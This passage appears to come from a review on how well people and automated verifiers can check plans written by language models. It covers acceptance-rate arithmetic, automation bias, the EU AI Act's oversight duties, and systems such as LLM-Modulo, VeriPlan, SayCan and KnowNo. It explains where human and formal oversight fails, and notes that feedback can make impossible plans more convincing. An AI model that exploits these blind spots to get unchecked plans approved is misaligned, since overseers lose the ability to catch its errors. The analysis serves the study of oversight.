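The planner's reliability often matters more than the checker's skill. Suppose the checker accepts 90 percent of valid plans, and we want 95 percent of accepted plans to be valid. If only 30 percent of the planner's plans are valid, the checker can accept no more than 2 percent of the invalid ones. If 90 percent are valid, the checker can accept 43 percent of the invalid ones. Even if a better planner raised the share of valid plans from 30 to 90 percent but made mistakes that were harder to spot, so that the checker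 accepted 60 percent of invalid plans instead of 30 percent, 93 percent of accepted plans would be valid.

The user rarely knows p for a boiler repair or a mountain route. A user who assumes that 90 percent of the plans are valid will expect 96 percent of the plans they accept to work. If only 30 percent are valid, just 56 percent of the accepted plans will work. A good planner also makes rejections less informative. In the third row of the table, more than half of the rejected plans would have worked.

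### Asking again until a plan looks right

Someone who doesn't like a chatbot's plan can ask for another, which is risky when no plan can work. Suppose the sofa does not fit through the house by any route, and the owner accepts each invalid plan with probability 0.3. If the attempts are independent, the chance that they accept one within k attempts is

1 − (1 − b)ᵏ

With five attempts, the chance that the sofa's owner accepts an impossible plan is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 percent. Repeated attempts help an expert who can recognize a valid plan, but they only give the owner more chances to make a mistake. A more careful owner, with b at 0.1, would still accept an impossible plan 41 percent of the time.

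In practice, people don't know whether their task is possible. Suppose half of all requests are impossible and the planner gets 60 percent of its plans right for the other half, so 30 percent of all plans are valid. If a checker with the original rates (a = 0.9, b = 0.3) sees one plan per request, about 56 percent of the plans they accept are valid. If they can ask for up to five plans per request, they accept one for 91 percent of requests, but only 45 percent of those accepted plans are valid. The share falls because the checker usually accepts a plan early when the task is possible, so most of the extra attempts go to impossible tasks.

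Each rejection therefore makes it more likely that the task is impossible. In this example, the chance rises from 50 percent to 81 percent after two rejections. If the checker then accepts the third plan, that plan has a 28 percent chance of being valid, half that of a plan accepted on the first attempt. A user who counted rejections could stop after two or three and find out whether the task can be done.

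Real attempts aren't independent. If the model keeps offering much the same plan, the owner may keep rejecting it, which makes false acceptance less likely. But people usually say what they dislike. If the owner objects that the sofa will catch on the banister, the next plan may include lifting it over the banister, which answers the objection even though the staircase is still too narrow. The plans can then become more convincing with every attempt while remaining impossible, much as training on approval can make wrong answers more persuasive. The experiments on checking plans did not measure this effect, and the results from the revised plans for the two-gripper robot were inconclusive.

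### Knowing what the plan requires and seeing the place

A checker can't reject a plan for a fault they have no way of noticing. Let h be the share of invalid plans whose only fault is of this kind, either because the checker doesn't know about a precondition or because they can't see that it is false. These plans look just like valid ones, so the checker accepts them at the same rate, a. If they accept a share b₀ of the other invalid plans, their overall rate of false acceptance is

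b = h·a + (1 − h)·b₀

A careful reader might accept 90 percent of valid plans and only 10 percent of the invalid plans whose faults they could notice. If a quarter of invalid plans have only hidden faults, and the reader accepts these as often as valid plans, they accept 30 percent of invalid plans overall (b = 0.225 + 0.075). Their approval then multiplies the odds that a plan is valid by a/b, or 3. A reader who rejected every plan with a noticeable fault (b₀ = 0) could raise this ratio only to 1/h, where h is the share of invalid plans with only hidden faults. That limit is 4 when h is a quarter and 2 when h is half, and reading more slowly does not change it.

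Knowledge of the preconditions lowers h. Someone who knows that bleach and acidic descaler produce chlorine can reject the cleaning plan at a glance, but studying the plan for longer won't help someone who doesn't know this. The knowledge needed can be narrow. To check a plan for moving a sofa, it may be enough to know that the tightest point is usually a turn or a door, and to measure both.

Seeing the actual state also lowers h. An experienced plumber who read the tap plan in an office would have missed the seized stopcock, just as the owner did. The plumber can sometimes ask questions by phone while the owner goes to look. Without those questions, the owner would not know which facts about the house to report.

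An on-site check also goes out of date. A trail that hikers check on Monday can have snow on it by Saturday, so the check has to happen close to when the plan depends on it. Some facts, such as whether a pipe behind a wall has corroded, stay hidden until work begins.

### Enough time, and the pull toward approval

Finding a conflict between steps takes time. Comparing every pair of steps, at ten seconds a pair, would take seven and a half minutes for a 10-step plan and more than an hour for a 30-step plan. Keeping a written record of the state is quicker, because the reader updates it once per step, but hardly anyone does this with a chatbot's answer.

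People who have time to check an answer may not check it. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, discuss a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people think at first that the ball costs 10 cents. The bat would then cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20, so the ball must cost 5 cents. The arithmetic is easy, yet about half the students at the most selective American universities get the puzzle wrong, as do about 90 percent at some less selective ones. They had all the information they needed, but many accepted the first answer that came to mind without checking it.

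The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career studying such errors, while Gary Klein, also a psychologist, studied experts whose intuitions were good. They wrote the article to find out where they disagreed, and found that they mostly agreed. They both concluded that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, because it often depends on how well the information fits together rather than how good it is. Plans from language models usually fit together well on the surface. A reader's certainty may therefore come from the writing, and asking readers how sure they are would not reveal their rate of false acceptance.

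Automation bias may make people check a plan even less when it comes from a machine. Kahneman and Klein cite research by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick which found that human operators become more passive and less vigilant when algorithms are in charge. Someone reading a chatbot's plan is in a slightly different position from an operator watching a machine run, but may be just as inclined to leave the work to the machine.

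To see what this does to the value of approval, suppose that a checker accepts a share d of plans without reading them and judges the rest as before. Their acceptance rates become

a′ = d + (1 − d)·a

b′ = d + (1 − d)·b

If a person approves half the plans without checking them, the chance of accepting a valid plan (a) rises from 0.9 to 0.95, but the chance of accepting an invalid one (b) rises from 0.3 to 0.65. The ratio a/b falls from 3 to about 1.5. With a poor planner, whose plans are valid 30 percent of the time (p = 0.3), the share of accepted plans that are valid drops from 56 to 39 percent. With a good planner (p = 0.9), it drops only from 96 to 93 percent.

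Skipping the check is a fairly sensible way to save time when the planner is good at the task, and people may hardly notice the extra failures. The habit becomes a problem if they keep it for a task the planner is much worse at. Someone who has stopped reading a chatbot's recipes closely, with no bad results, might give a mountain route it planned the same quick look.

Klein's premortem method may counteract this pull. A team imagines that its plan has been carried out and ended in disaster, and everyone takes two minutes to write down why it failed. One person could do the same by imagining the sofa stuck on the landing and asking what went wrong. This directs their attention to the house and the people doing the lifting, whereas someone reading a plan step by step mostly checks whether each step sounds reasonable.

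The premortem is based on research, which Kahneman and Klein also cite, showing that people can think of more criticisms when they are told that an outcome is certain. Those extra criticisms aren't necessarily good ones. If a premortem lowered b, the approval rate for plans that would fail, from 0.3 to 0.2, but also lowered a, the rate for plans that would work, from 0.9 to 0.6, the ratio of a to b would still be 3. The checker would reject more plans of both kinds. A premortem also can't supply knowledge that none of the participants have.

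### What past plans can teach

Kahneman and Klein give two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough for visible signs to predict what will happen, and the person must have had the chance to learn those signs through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

The fire commanders Klein studied worked in an environment regular enough to learn to predict, and had more than a decade of experience in it. They had to decide too fast to compare options, and Klein found that they usually drew on that experience to think of only one plan. They imagined carrying it out, changed it if they saw a problem, and looked for another only if they couldn't easily fix it. They were checking plans much as a user checks an AI's plan, but they could anticipate how flames would spread through a building and recognize signs that a house might collapse. By contrast, experts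 who make long-term political forecasts do no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein attribute this to an environment too irregular for anyone to learn to predict.

Most household jobs meet the first condition, because water, weight and wood behave the same way every time. The second condition is harder to meet. A home cook learns within the hour whether a recipe worked, and may cook several hundred times a year. The same person might replace a boiler twice in their life. Their judgment can therefore be good evidence about a recipe, but is little better than a stranger's about a boiler repair.

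People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the case of an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He examined their tongues without washing his hands in between, and so gave them the disease he had predicted. Plans can mislead people in milder ways. A handy person who silently fills in a missing step while following a plan may remember the plan as good. Hikers who carry too little water on a cool day get home safely and may conclude they packed enough. People also never find out whether the plans they rejected would have worked.

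A few successes prove less than they seem to. If n similar plans have all worked, the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with this record, at the usual 95 percent level, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a person has approved ten plans and all of them worked, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the failure rate of the plans they approve is 26 percent. With 30 such plans, it is about 10 percent. The plans must also be of the same kind, since ten recipes that worked are little evidence about a plan for a boiler.

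Even professionals can misjudge where their experience ends. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and consider it the norm. Auditors, for instance, may be good with hard figures such as unpaid invoices but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. A plumber's approval of a boiler plan is good evidence about the pipes, but perhaps not about the wiring. Kahneman and Klein think people in some professions, such as engineers and weather forecasters, know their limits fairly well because they get clear feedback and their mistakes have direct consequences. Someone using a chatbot for a new task has had no such chance to learn their limits.

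### A trial that can be undone

Trying part of a plan before committing to it can reveal faults nobody thought of. The sofa's owner could cut a piece of cardboard to the sofa's length and height and carry it up the stairs. If it gets stuck, they have lost ten minutes and some cardboard, and they didn't need to predict which corner would cause the problem.

If a trial exposes a share t of the invalid plans that the checker would otherwise accept, and stops none of the valid ones, the rate of false acceptance falls to

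b(1 − t)

With t at 0.8, b falls from 0.3 to 0.06. Even with the poor planner, 87 percent of accepted plans would be valid, compared with 56 percent without the trial. But the trial only tests what it reproduces, so a trial with cardboard can show whether the sofa fits but not whether two people can lift it.

Being able to undo a plan also means that approval doesn't have to be as reliable. Suppose success is worth G to the user and failure costs them L. Going ahead is better than doing nothing, on average, if

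V > L / (G + L)

If failure would do about as much harm as success would do good, as with a new recipe, any chance of success above 50 percent is enough, so the 56 percent from the first example is sufficient. If failure would do nine times as much harm, the plan needs at least a 90 percent chance of working. A user can reduce the harm from failure by doing the reversible steps first, for example by fitting the bookcase together dry before gluing it.

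The user still has to recognize that the trial has failed and then stop, which the climbers on Mount Shasta did not do at noon.

### Experts who judged research ideas

Expertise might seem to provide most of these conditions. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested how well experts' opinions of ideas for language model research hold up once somebody has carried out the ideas. In an earlier study, experts had given higher scores to ideas from an AI agent that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet than to ideas from other experts.

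Si and colleagues then recruited 43 researchers and gave each a random idea from their preferred topics, without saying whether a person or the AI had written it. Nineteen received a human idea and 24 an AI idea. The researchers had three months, worked for 103 hours on average, and wrote a short paper about the results. They could change details of the experiments but not the central method. Fifty-eight expert reviewers, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, scored the finished projects from 1 to 10.

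| Score (1 to 10) | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas lost between 1.0 and 2.0 points, significantly more than the human ideas on all four measures. On the reviewers' overall scale, 5 means just below the standard of a major conference and 3 means a clear rejection. Stricter reviewing in the second round can't explain the difference, because it should have lowered the scores for human ideas just as much. In the end the human ideas scored higher on every measure, but there were so few projects that this could be due to chance.

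The first scores were also poor predictors of which ideas would do well. The correlation between overall scores before and after was −0.09 among the AI ideas and 0.16 among the human ideas, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Both figures are imprecise, and for the AI ideas the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.3. The experts' ratings may have had some predictive value, but probably not much. If they had none, they were like an approval with a equal to b.

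Si and colleagues compared the reviewers' comments to find out what had changed. Before the work began, reviewers often assumed that an idea would succeed when they judged it. One wrote that it would be a solid paper "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough". Afterward, nearly all reviewers considered the actual results, and they noticed weaknesses that the first reviewers had almost entirely overlooked, such as missing comparisons with existing methods or very high computing costs.

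Some of the AI's proposals depended on things that weren't available. One called for a dataset that, like the canyon in Peru, does not exist. Another relied on two datasets that lacked the information it needed about speakers' social backgrounds. To save time and money, the researchers replaced evaluations by people with automatic scoring in six of the AI's ideas but none of the human ones. A reviewer had praised the planned work with native speakers in one of the six as a possible major contribution. Leaving out all six did not change the main result, so these replacements explain only a small part of the fall in scores.

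A research project is harder to judge than a plan for a shelf or a boiler. Nobody knows whether a new method will work until researchers test it, whereas a plumber can often tell from known facts whether a repair will work. In Kahneman and Klein's terms, plumbing is probably the more regular environment, with quicker feedback. A repair also has a clear test of success, such as whether the tap still drips, while a project's success depended on other people's scores. And the researchers could use another dataset if one was missing, but a climber who reaches a cliff can't swap it for a path.

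The study shows that knowledge of a field is not enough when the outcome is hard to predict from the description. It doesn't show that a plumber's approval of a repair is worthless. It also suggests that experts, like lay people, can assume that a proposal's steps will succeed when they judge it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model, so newer models' ideas might lose fewer points, but the result about the reviewers is less likely to go out of date.

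### Competent overseers in EU law

The European Union's AI Act makes some of these conditions legal duties, but only for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's current text, requires providers (the companies that develop or sell such systems) to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, notice malfunctions, interpret and override their output, and stop them in a safe state. Providers must also enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias.

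Enabling people to oversee a system doesn't make them competent to do so. *Article 26*, also published by the European Commission, requires deployers, the organizations or people that use the system in their work, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 14 requires competence only for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database, where two competent people must normally confirm each match separately.

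*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for automation bias between providers and deployers. A provider can include a warning, but the deployer decides how much time the overseer has for each decision. Awareness alone may not help much, since a few of the block stackers handed in the AI's faulty plans despite a warning.

Neither article specifies how a deployer should establish that an overseer is competent. A deployer could measure b directly by mixing plans with known faults into the ones the overseer reviews. If the overseer rejected all of 30 faulty plans, their rate of false acceptance would probably be below 10 percent. The poor planner in the first example would require a rate below 2 percent, and to show that, the overseer would have to reject all of about 150 faulty plans. The faults would have to resemble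 real ones, or the test would measure the wrong skill.

These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and came into force on 27 July 2026. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, lawmakers hurried it through so that the new deadlines would take effect before the original one, 2 August 2026. AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III. For high-risk AI in products already subject to EU safety rules, the date is now 2 August 2028.

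The rules requiring competent oversight won't apply to a person who asks a chatbot for a plan at home. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's list of definitions, doesn't count anyone using AI for a personal, non-professional activity as a "deployer", so neither a homeowner replacing a tap nor anyone else has a duty to appoint a competent overseer for the job.

The chatbot's provider would still have duties under Article 14 if the chatbot were high-risk, but a general-purpose chatbot that suggests a walk probably isn't. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, classification depends on a system's intended purpose and how people use it, so calling it "just a chatbot" doesn't settle the question. Its examples of uses that need closer attention include ranking job applicants and assessing creditworthiness, which are very different from planning a hike.

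A household robot is a less clear case. Under the amended Act, software that serves only convenience or user assistance and has no safety function is not a safety component, but software whose failure would endanger health and safety is. That could include the program that plans a robot's movements around people. Such software is high-risk only if the product also requires a safety assessment by an outside body. Even then, an owner who uses the robot only at home is not a deployer, so Article 26 does not require them to be competent to approve its plans.

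The competence rule doesn't cover all professional use either. A plumbing firm that asks an ordinary chatbot for a repair plan is a deployer, but Article 26 covers only high-risk systems. A broader duty concerns AI literacy, the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way. The Omnibus softened this duty, so firms must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy but no longer have to ensure it. The duty covers staff and others who operate AI on the firm's behalf, but not customers who read a chatbot's plan at home.

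## Checks that do not rest on the user's judgement

Someone who can't judge a boiler repair or a robot's plan can have a program test it or ask a person who knows more. Researchers have built several systems that do part of the checking. Each one needs knowledge that the user may lack, so it matters where that knowledge comes from.

### A loop that releases only plans that pass

Kambhampati and colleagues doubt that language models can plan by themselves, but propose using them in a framework called LLM-Modulo, where a language model writes a plan and a group of programs called critics tests it. Hard critics check that the plan is correct, including its preconditions, timing and resources. Soft critics check style and preferences, and another language model can fill this role. If the plan fails, a controller program combines the critics' feedback into a new prompt and the language model tries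 again. The system releases a plan only when it has passed every hard critic.

For the mug plan, a verifier would report that "open fridge" requires an empty hand, giving the hint that would otherwise have to come from an expert user. It also determines when to stop prompting. Kambhampati and colleagues keep people out of the repeated prompting because of the Clever Hans effect and because it would take too much of their time. Users help at the start by completing the task description. Experts help once per domain by correcting the verifier's domain model, which a language model can draft.

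In 2023, Valmeekam and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could correct its plans using feedback from VAL, a program that checks plans against a domain model and identifies their faults. For each of three puzzles, they took 50 problems that GPT-4 had failed and allowed up to 15 rounds of feedback.

| Puzzle | Solved at the first attempt (%) | Failed problems repaired (of 50) | Average rounds per repair | Estimated total solved (%) |
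|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 34 | 41 (82%) | 3.7 | 88 |
| Logistics (delivering packages) | 14 | 35 (70%) | 3.3 | 74 |
| Blocksworld, disguised names | 4 | 5 (10%) | 7.0 | 14 |

The last column assumes that the 50 problems were typical of all the failures. We can't tell how much VAL's descriptions of the faults contributed, because the study didn't compare them with a plain "wrong, try again". In *CAPE*'s household tests, a bare report of failure helped almost as much as an explanation.

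When names were disguised, GPT-4 seldom found a working plan, and the loop can't make up for that. Success also stayed low on a travel-planning benchmark, where the best earlier methods had succeeded 0.7 percent of the time with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Kambhampati and colleagues report a rate of about 4 percent within ten rounds of the loop. But when the loop fails, the user knows because it returns no plan, whereas GPT-4 alone would have returned a faulty one.

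Plans from the strongest current models need fewer repairs, at least on formal puzzles, but a verifier still helps, because even Gemini 3.1 Pro failed almost a third of Corrêa and colleagues' problems.

If a complete domain model exists, a classical planner can also repair the plan. Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4's plans to LPG, a planner that starts from a draft and removes its faults, and every plan it returned was valid. In Blocksworld, LPG needed 8.9 search steps on average with GPT-4's draft and 15.8 without a draft. When the names in the problem were disguised, the draft did not reduce the number of steps. Kambhampati and colleagues acknowledge that a classical planner can use far fewer resources on problems it can handle, but they recommend their loop for the many real tasks that are hard to express in a planner's language.

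### Who checks the domain model?

VAL is sound, meaning that it never passes a plan that is invalid according to its domain model. However, the domain model may be wrong or incomplete.

Suppose the sofa can't fit through the bedroom door and nobody has entered the door's width in the domain model. The verifier will pass any plan that obeys the rules it has, so the loop runs the same risk as an owner who keeps asking for new plans. If a quarter of the language model's plans pass, the chance that the loop releases an impossible plan within 15 independent attempts is 1 − 0.75¹⁵, or about 99 percent. Feedback may make this happen sooner, because it helps the language model remove every fault except the one the domain model leaves out.

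The VAL test could not reveal this problem, because the rules of Blocksworld are complete by definition. A plan for a real home requires general rules, the current state of the house and a goal. A plumber could write a rule about stopcocks that applies to every house, but somebody still has to try the stopcock in the particular house. VAL does not check whether any of this information is correct.

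Drafting the domain model with a language model saves experts work, but the language model may make the same mistake in both the domain model and the plan. For example, it may omit the rule that a one-armed robot needs a free hand to open a door, and also produce a plan that breaks this rule. The verifier will then miss the error. An expert who corrects the draft can prevent this, but only by noticing that the rule is missing.

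### Rules in the user's own words

Most people will never have a domain model of their home, but they can say what they want from a plan. *VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that turns these wishes into formal rules and tests plans against them. The rules use linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "at every moment" and F means "at some moment". "A U B" means that A holds until B happens, and that B does happen.

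| Wish | Formal rule |
|---|---|
| Never leave these two people alone together | G ¬alone_together |
| Give the cook a snack during the cooking | F (cooking ∧ snack_given) |
| Paint the walls before installing the toilet | ¬install_toilet U paint_walls |

The user types a request in ordinary language. GPT-4 picks out the rules, fits each one to a template (such as a fixed appointment or an order of events), and writes a formula. The system then translates the formula back into English, and the user ticks the correct rules. The system removes any rule left unticked. The user also sets how strictly each rule applies, using a slider.

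GPT-4 writes a plan, and the system converts it into a formal description of the plan's states. A model checker, a program that examines every state, lists the rules that the plan breaks. GPT-4 gets up to three attempts. If they all fail, the system asks the user to change or relax the rules.

Twelve people aged 19 to 48 tried the system on tasks such as cooking a dinner for guests with different diets. They also tried versions with some features removed. On questionnaires, they rated the full system significantly better than GPT-4 alone for performance (p = 0.001), usefulness (p = 0.026) and satisfaction (p = 0.010). Lee and colleagues did not report how many of the finished plans were valid, so these ratings don't show that the plans were more likely to work.

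The study suggests that confirming rules is useful. When people could not correct the system's interpretation of what they wanted, five of the twelve gave up after at most two attempts because the rules were wrong.

*U-Define* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later system by some of the same researchers, replaces the templates and sliders by letting users write any rule they like and mark it as hard or soft. The model checker tests the hard rules, and GPT-4 gives the plan one to five stars for the soft ones. The user sees three plans, with the one that breaks the fewest hard rules first. Unlike LLM-Modulo, this system shows plans that have failed the test, so the user still makes the final decision, with a list of broken rules as a guide.

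Twelve everyday users aged 19 to 42 planned a holiday, a wedding or a dinner party. They rated the full system significantly higher for performance, usefulness and satisfaction than the version without rules, and had to correct their rules less often. But their ratings did not differ significantly between the full system and a version with only soft rules, where GPT-4's opinion was the only check. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. Still, user ratings seem a poor test of whether formal verification makes plans more reliable.

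Six of the twelve were frustrated because the system had misread a hard rule or missed a violation, and these are only the mistakes that people noticed.

Six professionals also tried the system on tasks from their own work, such as a bathroom renovation or a graduation ceremony. Many of their rules could not be expressed in the system's logic, including a budget limit of $3,500 and a permit that takes a month. The system failed to verify the professionals' rules more often than the everyday users' rules, and the professionals rated its performance lower.

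### How accurate are the translations?

Lee and colleagues checked *U-Define*'s translations of 36 rules into formulas and report an accuracy of 83.12 percent. This figure measures how closely the text of each formula matched one the researchers had written, based on the number of characters that differed, rather than how many rules were translated correctly. The errors they list could affect as many as 21 of the 36 rules, if no rule had more than one.

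A one-character difference can change what a formula requires. "G ¬alone" means that nobody is ever left alone, while "F ¬alone" is true as long as there is one moment when nobody is alone. The translator made no mistakes with these operators, but it turned the rule about the cook's snack into "F (snack_given)", so a plan that offers the snack after dinner would pass.

Names can cause errors that are harder to see. Imagine a parent who writes that children must wear flotation devices during water activities, which becomes

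G (water_activity → flotation_device)

In logic, "if A then B" counts as true whenever A is false. A plan without flotation devices therefore passes the rule "if water_activity then flotation_devices" when the formal version of the plan labels the outing "pool_visit" instead. The *U-Define* translator used a wrong name for a fact in 13 cases. Some such mismatches produce a false alarm, which the user will probably notice, but others let a bad plan through without any message.

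Newer models translate much better. Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, had GPT-4o and GPT-5 turn plans from the PlanBench benchmark into formal models, with the goal written as a rule in temporal logic. A model checker then determined whether each plan was valid. For comparison, they asked each language model the same question directly. The last two columns were calculated from the precision and recall that they published.

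| Model and method | Accuracy (%) | No verdict (%) | Valid plans accepted (%) | Invalid plans accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, formal model | 52.06 | 34.61 | 46 | 40 |
| GPT-5, formal model | 95.89 | 6.87 | 93 | Under 1 |
| GPT-4o, direct answer | 80.37 | 0 | 68 | 3 |
| GPT-5, direct answer | 99.59 | 0 | Over 99 | Under 1 |

The accuracy figures leave out plans for which the model checker reached no verdict, usually because it could not read the formal model. If those count as failures, the formal method was right about 89 percent of the time with GPT-5 and 34 percent with GPT-4o. GPT-4o's translations were so inaccurate that the model checker, though it worked correctly, accepted invalid plans almost as often as valid ones. Its approval was therefore very weak evidence that a plan was valid.

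Both language models did better when they judged the plans directly. This conflicts with the 2024 argument by Kambhampati and colleagues that language models can't verify plans. In their group's tests, GPT-4 was no better at checking the colouring of a graph than at producing one, and it sometimes rejected correct answers when it criticized its own work. GPT-5's results suggest that the argument is out of date for puzzles whose rules are in the prompt, but they don't show how well GPT-5 would judge a plan for a house it knows little about.

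A formal model still has the advantage that someone can inspect it to see which rule a plan breaks. But Ramani and colleagues found that some of GPT-5's formal models passed the test without fully reflecting what the plan was meant to do. Finding such a mistake requires reading the model, which most users can't do.

### Approving rules instead of plans

A user who confirms rules is again judging whether text written by a language model looks right. Someone in a hurry may confirm "At some point, the cook gets a snack" because it sounds close enough to the original wish. A language model also translates the formula back into English, so the translation may hide a mistake in the formula.

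The list of rules that the user approves can be accurate but incomplete. *VeriPlan* and *U-Define* test plans against the rules that users state, so they can miss a precondition that the user doesn't know about. If a homeowner asks for a clean bathroom by noon, a plan that mixes bleach with descaler can satisfy every rule on the list. This is the qualification problem again, and seeing "no violations" may make the homeowner less likely to consider what the list omits.

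Even people who know the rules may not write them down. All six professionals who used *U-Define* found it hard to collect and enter the many rules their work requires, partly because they normally follow these rules without thinking.

Users can also weaken a rule they should have kept. One *VeriPlan* task was to escort three family members through a hospital, one at a time, without leaving certain pairs alone. Hospital safety rules required the escort. One participant set the rule against walking unescorted to 70 percent and explained, "I was trying to negotiate, rather than having a binary choice." At that setting, the system could mark a plan as valid even though it broke the rule. People are especially likely to weaken a rule after several failed attempts, when the system suggests relaxing one. Rules about personal taste are good ones to relax, but a user has to know which rules are there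 for safety.

Approving rules should still be easier than approving a long plan. A user can judge most rules one at a time, and the model checker looks for conflicts between steps, which people find hard to spot. The user mainly has to supply knowledge about the task and the place. Someone planning a family holiday has most of that knowledge, but someone replacing a boiler may have very little.

Neither study measured how often people approve a wrong rule. Researchers could measure this by slipping some mistranslated rules into the list and counting how often people approve them. They could also leave out a necessary rule and see whether anyone asks for it.

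### Weighing a step by the robot's chance of success

A robot can learn some of its limits from practice, so nobody has to write them down. SayCan, the 2022 system in which Ahn and colleagues weighed a language model's suggestions by the robot's chance of success, relies on this. It picks the skill π with the highest value of

p(ℓ_π | i) · p(c_π | s, ℓ_π)

Here ℓ_π is the skill's description, such as "pick up the sponge", i is the instruction and s is the robot's current state. The first factor comes from the language model. The second is the robot's estimated chance of completing the skill. It comes from reinforcement learning, in which the robot gets a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, so its average expected reward equals its chance of success. Some of the knowledge came from people who watched videos of the robot and judged whether each attempt had worked.

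The formula prevents many impossible steps, but it only looks at the next one. These invented numbers show what could happen with the mug and the fridge:

| State | Skill | Useful next step | Chance of success | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand empty | Pick up mug | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.54 |
| | Open fridge | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| Holding mug | Open fridge | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| | Put mug on table | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

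The one-armed robot picks up the mug first because that step is possible. The chance of opening the fridge falls to zero only once the robot is holding the mug, so it has to put the mug down again. The language model can prevent this if it gives the better first step a higher probability. In one demonstration, the robot took a bag of chips out of a drawer, put it on the counter, closed the drawer and picked up the bag again.

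Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions. Three raters judged whether each plan could achieve the instruction, and three watched the robot carry it out. In both cases, two of the three had to agree.

| Test | Correct plan (%) | Successful execution (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Practice kitchen | 84 | 74 |
| Real office kitchen | 81 | 60 |
| Tasks with drawers (21 requests) | 100 | 33 |

Moving to the real kitchen hardly affected the plans, but it lowered the rate of successful execution by 14 points. In the drawer tasks, all 21 plans were correct, but two-thirds of the attempts failed because the robot handled drawers badly. Someone who read only the plans would have approved them all. The estimates of success could also be wrong, and they caused 35 percent of the errors. The language model caused the rest, often by stopping too early.

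In this version, the robot had no reliable way to notice that a skill had failed. Later systems added feedback. The one in *LADDER*, for example, retries failed steps.

### Knowing when to ask

A robot can also stop and ask a person when it is unsure. Deciding when to ask is difficult because a language model can be confident and wrong. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem with KnowNo, a system that uses a statistical method called conformal prediction.

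Suppose someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. A language model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and KnowNo adds E, "an option not listed here". The language model then gives each letter a probability. KnowNo needs a cutoff probability below which it can safely ignore an option.

It learns this from N example situations in which people have marked the right answer. For each example, it calculates

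κᵢ = 1 − f(xᵢ, yᵢ)

where f(xᵢ, yᵢ) is the probability that the language model gave to the right answer yᵢ in situation xᵢ. A high score means that the model thought the right answer unlikely. The user chooses an acceptable failure rate ε. KnowNo sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉ as its threshold, q̂. With 400 examples and a failure rate of 15 percent, this is the 341st score.

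In a new situation x, the system keeps every option y that is likely enough:

C(x) = {y : f(x, y) ≥ 1 − q̂}

If the 341st score is 0.88, for example, the system keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.12. Suppose the plastic bowl gets 0.55, the metal bowl 0.35 and everything else less than 0.12. Two options remain, so the robot asks which bowl the person means. If only one option remained, it would act without asking.

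The guarantee follows from a simple argument about ranks. If the new situation comes from the same source as the examples, its score is equally likely to land in any of the 401 positions among them. The chance that it is no higher than the 341st score is therefore at least 341/401, or just over 85 percent. In general,

P(y ∈ C(x)) ≥ 1 − ε

so the right answer is among the remaining options at least as often as the user requires. This holds even if the language model's probabilities are poor. A worse model just leaves more options and makes the robot ask more often. A particular set of 400 examples could be unlucky, so Ren and colleagues use a slightly stricter threshold, which makes the guarantee hold for 99 percent of such sets. For tasks with several steps, they score each example by the step at which the model gave the right answer the lowest probability, so that the guarantee covers the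 whole task.

| Test on a real robot | Target (%) | Correct plan (%) | Task completed (%) | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, several steps | 75 | 76 | 74 | At 58% of steps, in 92% of trials |
| The same, without help | | 41 | 38 | Never |
| Kitchen tasks, one step | 85 | 87 | 76 | In 67% of trials |
| The same, without help | | 62 | 51 | Never |

KnowNo met its targets for choosing the right plan, but it needed a lot of help. In the kitchen, the robot completed only 76 percent of the tasks because it sometimes failed at a step it had chosen correctly. The guarantee assumes that the robot can carry out the chosen action and that the text given to the language model describes every relevant object, so a metal bowl that the camera missed would never be among the options.

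It also assumes that the person answers correctly. That is reasonable if the question is which bowl they want. But if they don't know that metal can be dangerous in a microwave, they may choose the metal bowl, and the robot will put it in. In the kitchen test, the robot asked for help in 67 percent of trials. If people had answered one question in ten wrongly, the share of correct plans could have fallen by as much as 6.7 points, from 87 to about 80 percent. The loss would be much greater if the robot mostly asked about things its user didn't understand.

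Language models have improved since then, but as Sun and colleagues' tests showed, they still don't reliably stop when they lack information.

### What each method needs

| Method | Knowledge it needs | Who supplies it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Modulo with a verifier | The rules, the starting state and the goal | Experts write the rules, and the user describes the task | Anything missing or false in the domain model |
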